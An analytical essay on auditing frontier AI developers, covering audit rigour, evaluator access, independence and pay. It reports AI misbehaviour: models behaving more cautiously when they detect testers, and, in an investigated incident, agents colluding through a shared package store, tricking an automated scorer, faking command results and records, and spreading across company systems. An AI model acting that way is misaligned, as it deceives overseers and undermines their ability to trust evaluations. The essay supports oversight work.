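An AAL-4 audit should hold up even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat. The idea comes partly from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would work continuously, making surprise visits, offering bounties to whistleblowers, and taking apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Cheating should go undetected only if it relies on a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

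AAL-4 has all the obstacles of AAL-3 and more. Any alteration to an important log would have to be detectable, and the tools to guarantee this do not exist at the scale of a frontier developer. Governments would probably have to provide security clearances and enforcement. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Those dates now look optimistic, since Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026.

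Money is a smaller obstacle. Either of the top two levels would cost an estimated several million dollars a year, roughly what Anthropic took in every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is one in which the auditor finds no serious breach. Its value depends on how likely a breach was before the audit and on the detection rate, the chance that the auditor would find a breach if there were one.

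Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a developer has seriously breached its safety rules, and that the auditor never reports a breach that isn't there. If *p* is the chance of a breach before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, then the chance of a breach after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With a detection rate of 30%, this is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, divided by 0.14 + 0.8 = 0.94, or about 15%. With a detection rate of 90%, it is 0.02 divided by 0.82, or about 2.4%. The same arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 developers, 200 of which have a breach:

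| Detection rate | Breaches missed | Clean reports | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| 60% | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 2 | 802 | 0.2% |

A clean report from the weaker audit lowers the estimated chance of a breach only from 20% to 15%, which would hardly change a regulator's mind. But if a weak auditor finds a breach and can document it, the finding is as conclusive as one from a strong auditor.

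#### What determines the detection rate

An auditor has to examine the system where a breach occurred and then recognise the breach. If breaches are equally likely in every system, an auditor who examines a third of a company's systems and spots 90% of the breaches in them detects 30% of all breaches on average. Better testing of the same systems could raise that rate by at most about three percentage points, whereas examining every system equally well would triple it.

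Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why a sound finding about one system can mislead people about the whole company. The public version of a model might block every request about biological weapons while a research version inside the company has no safeguards. A model that refuses in conversation may behave differently inside software that lets it carry out long tasks. The company might also guard its public product well but the model's weights badly, so a thief could run a stolen copy without the product's classifiers.

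The detection rate also depends on whether the company is hiding the breach. An AAL-1 auditor might find 30% of careless errors but almost none of what the company deliberately conceals. If deception is the main worry, a clean report at that level barely changes the 20%.

Repeating an audit helps if the second auditor has different blind spots. After clean reports from two independent audits, each with a 30% detection rate, the chance of a breach would be about 11%. If both teams use the same methods on the same systems, and so miss the same breaches, the chance stays at about 15%.

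The percentages here are illustrative. To measure a real detection rate, someone would have to plant known faults in a developer's systems and count how many the auditors found.

The calculation also leaves out the effects an audit has before its report is published. A company that expects an audit may fix its problems in advance, and auditors usually let it correct any others they find before they publish. The chance of being caught also deters misconduct if punishment is likely, as in Feaver's model of soldiers and civilians. Even a weak audit can therefore make a company safer while giving outsiders little information about how safe it is.

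### Limits on what auditors can find

#### Models that recognise a test

Auditors who test a model assume that it behaves with them as it does with everyone else. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, which warned the tester, and this is no longer visible in newer models.

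A model that is more cautious when tested will refuse more biological requests than it does in public use, so its training will look more effective than it is. The problem should be smaller for the classifiers, which are separate programs and can apply the same rules to every user. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random samples of ordinary use would not reveal new problems before they occur. An auditor needs tests to judge a model before release, and samples from real use to check whether the tests were misleading.

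#### Findings that go out of date

A developer can change how an AI system behaves without changing the model itself, for example by loosening a classifier's threshold, connecting a new tool or sending some users' questions to a different model. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit each finding to the version and use that the auditor examined, and require a new assessment after an update.

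According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing ways around the safeguards. Findings about security controls and monitoring last longer, and those about who has authority to stop a release last longest. They also cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about three would be released between annual audits. An annual check suits a company's decision-making, but the claim about biological weapons needs a fresh check whenever the model or its classifiers change, and automated monitoring in between.

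#### Unsettled measurement

Even a fresh, honest test can measure the wrong thing. A model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may know textbook biology but be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work, so a high score can overstate the danger. Tests can also understate it if they cover facts but not planning over many steps. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors design their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. A developer and an auditor could disagree about a model's biological abilities and have no accepted way to settle it.

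According to the British institute UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as biological test questions and details of successful attacks. Publishing this material could help an attacker, or the questions could end up in a model's training text and spoil the test. But withholding it prevents other scientists from fully checking the auditor's work, so they have to trust the auditor, as the auditor had to trust the company.

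#### Too few auditors

Kalkar and colleagues describe the supply of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the developers' staff. Many evaluators share friends, professional networks and views about which risks matter, so a whole team may overlook the same thing. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. He also thinks access to staff matters more than access to documents, and says a million documents can leave an auditor as helpless as none. Checking the biological safeguards properly would require biologists, specialists in attacking models, security engineers and people who know how to interview staff, and few organisations employ all of them.

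### A profession that does not yet exist

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Critics say that nobody can supply these audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that when a Senate committee discussed the bill in May 2026, the Republican leader, John Curran, said nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the work and moved the deadline back a year. TechNet, a technology trade group, still complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certification.

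The final Illinois law requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but no licensing board exists to decide who has it. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column first published by the Chicago Tribune, James and Chase Malackowski write that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but have yet to build expertise in frontier models into their methods. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. Standards bodies write methods and leave the auditing to others. The Malackowskis run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from a new profession,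 but their description agrees with what Kalkar and colleagues found.

In their account, measurement usually comes first and a profession grows up around it, so they do not regard the gap as a flaw in the law. The Chicago Board of Trade created standard grades for grain. Underwriters Laboratories began later in the same city, in 1894, when an insurance investigator started testing electrical products that were burning down buildings. They also cite the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which made independent audits a routine part of selling shares.

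The precedents are encouraging but imperfect. American states had been licensing accountants since 1896, so Congress was giving more work to an existing profession. Electrical testers learned quickly from their mistakes because bad products caused fires. Auditors of biological safeguards may go for years without learning whether their tests were any good, because it might take a disaster to expose a bad test.

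NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) replies to the trade groups that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement gives them a reason to develop the missing methods. It also argues that the unsettled science matters less because the auditor only has to check whether a developer follows its own published framework, not how dangerous a model is or whether its safeguards are adequate. This is the most convincing of the replies, though it depends on the audit's narrow scope. In the terms used above, Illinois has ordered a compliance review, which a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

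Even this modest audit depends on how developers write their frameworks. NYU Stern warns that several contain promises too vague to check, such as a statement that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts. If a framework said only this about testing safeguards against biological weapons, the company could consult nobody and an auditor would have no breach to report.

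## Access: what outside evaluators are allowed to see

Even a precise safety promise is hard to audit if the developer withholds the relevant records. Developers offer outside evaluators access ranging from an ordinary customer account to a desk, a company laptop and colleagues to question.

### Degrees of access

The lowest level of access is use of the public product. Anyone with an account can record what a model answers, which requests it refuses and whether known tricks get past its safeguards. Refusals are hard to interpret because the tester can't see whether they came from the model or from a separate classifier that the company could switch off.

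With query access, the developer lets an evaluator send a model large numbers of requests on special terms, for example with the classifiers off or the model's written reasoning visible. The evaluator can then look for rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 5,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 98% chance of missing the failure, compared with about 2% for one who makes 20,000.

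Access to unreleased models lets an evaluator judge whether a model is fit to release, or whether one already in use inside the company is dangerous. It can also change an evaluator's view of the whole company. In the autumn of 2026 METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, using scores for unreleased models that it knew only by codenames. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic who saw only the public models could have argued that the scores had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

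Evaluators need more than early access. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call these tests audits. In the discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one contributor recalls that it was also hard for a company to keep a model running for outsiders while its engineers were overhauling their systems. The same contributor suggests that if at least ten people at a laboratory can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

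Model internals are the weights and the intermediate values that a model computes while producing an answer. Researchers who can see them can look for signs that a model treats a request as a test. They can also retrain a copy to check whether the model has an ability it appears to lack. This could help with models that behave better when they recognise an evaluator, since the evaluator no longer has to rely on behaviour alone.

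Training data and code can help explain why a model behaves as it does. After the July 2026 incident, METR published a list of questions that an investigation should answer. The Decoder reports that some concerned root causes, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, had encouraged the misbehaviour. Another question was whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Both would be very hard to answer from the model's outputs.

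Staff and records such as incident logs, internal messages and drafts provide the best evidence of whether a company followed its own rules and what its managers knew. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Such material helps outsiders test a company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research and development. After reading nonpublic material behind the argument, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. This finding does not show that the models were unsafe, because a company can also argue poorly for the safety of a safe model.

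Employee-like access combines most of these forms of access and removes the need to ask for each item. An evaluator with a staff account can search the code, follow leads between documents and ask colleagues about anything odd. The main benefit is finding problems that nobody mentioned and that no outsider would have known to ask about. Even a short stay can be productive. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and testers found new vulnerabilities in both.

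### METR's investigation of the July incident

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much access affects what investigators find. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research and worked under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first agreed to two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all between July 29 and August 16.

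OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages.

#### Three visits, three pictures

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 message board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. The investigators' first draft noted that they could not draw confident conclusions.

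During the second visit, the evaluators tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked messages about the attack at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They needed the fuller set to learn that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, they would have missed most of the activity and one of their main findings.

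The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of those agents were apparently trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Stealing answers was a secondary aim. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the result of a command, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

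#### AI agents as research assistants

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

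The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, even though it had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign of deception but doubted they would have caught it. They checked some of the model's work by hand, and they say they could not have completed an inquiry of this size in the time without AI help. Their figures for how many agents took part are probably sound, because several separate checks support them. Their account of the agents' motives deserves less confidence, because it depends more heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading.

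#### What they could not establish

The investigators had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either, so even the ten-person rule would not have helped. Without the model, the investigators could not rerun the scenario with different instructions to see whether the agents would have stopped or gone further.

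The evaluators also worked to an agreed list of seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they acted and reasoned. The list excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. By July 19, agents had gained control of more of OpenAI's systems, including the one that hosted the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted important messages before then, but could not rule it out.

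METR had estimated in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI deserves some credit for the result because it kept widening access when the investigators showed that their data had gaps, but each extension was the company's decision. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgments in drafting. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason for that worry.

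### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His plan began with embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months. In response, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators and give them employee-like access.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first partner the same month: Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but said the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind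 of work over five years.

The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is more definite. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company telling staff they can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR can therefore largely choose whom to question. The team can study the level of risk, particular incidents and the company's practices. Press accounts mention no end date.

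The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, meaning the design of the neural network. Without customer data, evaluators will find it harder to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. The exclusion of architecture may matter less. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

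METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic, the highest of the company's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is in the lowest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish more freely.

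METR's six evaluators may also be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but his concern is supported by METR's experience at OpenAI, where three people had more data from a single incident than they could read.

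#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Goodfire, the newcomer among the four, is a company that studies what happens inside models.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Open to view |
|---|---|---|---|
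| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its behaviour, monitoring alerts |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Selected models, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems |
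| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Use model internals to monitor and debug training | Not stated | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a definition |

Some of this access is deep. METR can examine how a model behaved while OpenAI was still training it, which bears on the root causes that were off limits in August. Apollo will test four claims in turn, beginning with whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developer. Apollo could not do this with query access alone.

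But OpenAI restricts the assessors much more tightly than it would an employee. It can choose which staff Apollo questions, and Transluce can meet only researchers it has approved in advance. In many cases it also approves the members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes these criticisms, but they rest on the published terms. The assessors have no access to Slack, the messaging service where much of a company's daily discussion takes place. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee reveals something embarrassing, Apollo may therefore be unable to publish it.

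METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic it can look into incidents and the company's general conduct, while at OpenAI its work covers one training run, and a second project is still under negotiation. In October METR had said that a proper alignment assessment would require a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, private interviews with staff, and access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement covers less than METR proposed.

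Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, described the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that the pledge should already have given them. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators, which would weaken the interviews regardless of the written terms.

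OpenAI calls the six-week review of selected material a first phase. A company can reasonably start with a pilot, but this one is far from what Altman promised.

### Secrecy, leaks and what the safeguards cost

Developers object that the details evaluators most need are often the ones competitors would pay for. The data and methods behind a new ability may explain both why a model is dangerous and why it sells. A person familiar with the laboratories' dealings told Reuters, in an article CNA carried, that this overlap leads to disputes.

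Leaks could also make AI more dangerous. In November Anthropic withheld many details of METR's study of how AI was speeding up its research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. But METR had seen the data, so his argument supports limits on publication more than limits on access. The risk with access is that an evaluator who works for several developers will carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

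Developers also worry about theft of the model weights. Every additional account gives attackers another way in, and evaluators are small organisations that attackers have already targeted. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, expects rising security requirements to make outside access harder. But evaluators seldom need to take the weights away, and can run experiments on the developer's own machines.

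Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms. Several protections could work for AI, but each makes the evaluator's job harder.

With an on-site reading room, evaluators see sensitive material only at the company and take out only what the company clears. METR's work at OpenAI came close to this. The investigators wrote part of their text after leaving, when they could no longer open the transcripts. They lost track of which agent had written one passage, and in another case could not confirm whether an agent had carried out an experiment it had agreed to. More days on site, or permission to return and check a draft against the evidence, would reduce such gaps.

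A restricted sub-team is a small part of the evaluator's staff that sees the most sensitive material under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic has a version of this with METR, whose researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. The restriction limits leaks, but it also prevents most of METR from checking conclusions that will carry METR's name. Those checks matter because experts in the field often disagree. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own researchers had some disagreements about the speed-up at Anthropic. The evaluator could reduce the problem by adding a senior reviewer to the sub-team who had no part in the original analysis.

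Under an exclusivity period, an evaluator would agree not to work for a developer's rivals until the secrets it had seen were out of date. While there are so few qualified evaluators, this safeguard probably has the greatest drawbacks. If Anthropic had required six months of exclusivity from METR in October, METR could not have gone into OpenAI in November, and nobody could have compared the two from inside. The evaluator would also depend on one developer for its access. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

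Evaluators could use automated summaries to learn about material they aren't allowed to read. An AI system would go through the secret files and report, for instance, whether a training run had rewarded cheating, without revealing how the run worked. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for information too sensitive to share directly. But the OpenAI investigators, who could open the original transcripts, found serious mistakes in AI-written analysis, and an evaluator with only the summary would have no way to catch them. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, the evaluator would also have to trust the company and the model under examination. As a compromise, a member of the restricted sub-team could read a random sample of the originals and publish how often the summaries were wrong.

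## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

Checking a sample of the original documents would expose bad summaries only if the auditor was willing to report the errors. Independence means that the auditor has no financial, operational or personal ties that would give it something to lose by reporting an unfavourable finding.

Financial ties include the audit fee, shares in the developer and the prospect of a job there. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some of the people best able to assess AI models will come from the developers, and may hold shares in them that they can't yet sell. Operational ties arise when the auditor needs something other than money from the developer, such as computing credits, office space or early access to the next model. Personal ties are friendships, romances and old working relationships.

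An independent auditor can still be incompetent. An accountant with no ties to Anthropic would have no conflict of interest in examining its biological safeguards, but might not know what to look for. An auditor who isn't independent can still act in good faith. If his sister runs the developer's safety team, he may write a fair report, but readers can't tell whether he softened it for her sake.

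### How auditee-pays lowers standards

Under auditee-pays, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. This can weaken audits even if every auditor is honest.

Suppose three out of ten auditors would pass a borderline safeguard and seven would fail it. The developer talks to several of them, reads their past reports and hires one of the three. It gets a favourable report and has no reason to change firms the next year. The stricter auditors win less work and train fewer people, so more newcomers learn from the lenient firms. Even though every auditor has reported honestly, after a few years most working auditors consider such a safeguard adequate.

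The auditor who got the job also has a reason to keep it. Let *F* be the yearly profit from the client, *n* the number of further years the auditor hopes to keep it, and *q* the chance that a bad finding would end the relationship. Let *e* be the chance that someone later exposes a lenient report, and *L* what exposure would cost the auditor. Leniency pays if

*q* × *n* × *F* > *e* × *L*.

If an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer, expects five more years of work and has an even chance of being dismissed over a bad finding, reporting one costs it an expected $500,000. If leniency has a 2% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $25 million to make strictness more profitable. A large accounting firm has that much to lose, but a small evaluator may not. The chance of exposure may also be very low in AI, where a weak test of biological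 safeguards could go unnoticed for years.

Few auditors would make this calculation consciously. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

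Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the work.

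#### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
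- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants, which served as controls, kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of these plants.

#### How often auditors reported falsely

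In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) in boiler gases, but back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

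Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings at control plants as compliant, while back-checks found 56%. The new rules cut this 29-percentage-point gap to about five points. Better auditors can't explain the change, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it.

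#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be around 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

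The share of readings within the legal limits hardly moved, because the dirtiest plants made the reductions and most of them stayed over the limit. These plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the share was below 10%. A few very dirty control plants also inflate the estimated average reduction. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

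The researchers tested all the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also warned that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

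### Credit ratings and company accounts

Similar conflicts exist in richer countries with more developed audit markets. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this arrangement. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that assessed the same collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both found what one would expect if the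 payer influenced the rating.

Reformers of the credit rating agencies mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to require payment up front, so issuers could no longer see a rating and then decline to pay for it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services the agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

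In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the US energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect and discipline auditors, barred them from selling many other services to audit clients, and gave independent directors, instead of managers, the job of choosing the auditor. Three former heads of the SEC wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it, and companies still pay the firms that audit them.

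The record since 2002 is mixed. American companies' corrections to past accounts peaked around 2006 and then fell for years, as one would expect if closer checks first exposed old errors and then prevented new ones. But Congress passed several reforms at once, so the trend doesn't show how much auditor independence contributed. The oversight board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. They pick many audits that look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the whole market. Still, it suggests that a system in which companies pay their own auditors needs permanent inspection.

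### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that the same auditors can report very differently when the auditee no longer chooses or pays them. The effect would probably not be the same size in AI audits, because many of the Indian auditors were inventing data and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do so. AI evaluators are more likely to interpret ambiguous evidence generously, which back-checks would expose less clearly.

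Back-checks are also harder to design for AI models. A college technician can measure the dust in a chimney with the same instrument the auditor used, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. A second team could still rerun a random sample of the first team's tests and check whether the transcripts support the first team's conclusions.

Random assignment works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, while a regulator of frontier developers might find three or four qualified organisations, most of which have already worked with the developer being audited. Assignment would still help because the developer could not dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

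Duflo and colleagues suggest that audit assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. This applies strongly to AI, since METR's team at OpenAI was still finding gaps in its data on its last visit. They also think reputation matters more in concentrated markets, because each of the few large auditors has a reputation to protect, but they note that American experience shows that even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulation. AI auditing has few buyers as well as few sellers, so an evaluator that upsets one developer may lose a fifth of its potential clients.

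### Who pays AI evaluators today

#### METR

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it says it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if the employees were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

METR depends on philanthropy instead. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million in six months. Its supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk research. The UK AI Security Institute has also given money, and the European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Developers therefore cannot reduce METR's income by ending a contract.

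METR still needs developers for access and computing, including large numbers of free tokens that it uses for research as well as evaluations. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its May 2026 study of agents at four companies, shows how this dependence can affect a report. METR wrote that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. It stood by its conclusions, but an auditor with a legal right of access could have given readers more help in identifying which company had the worst problems.

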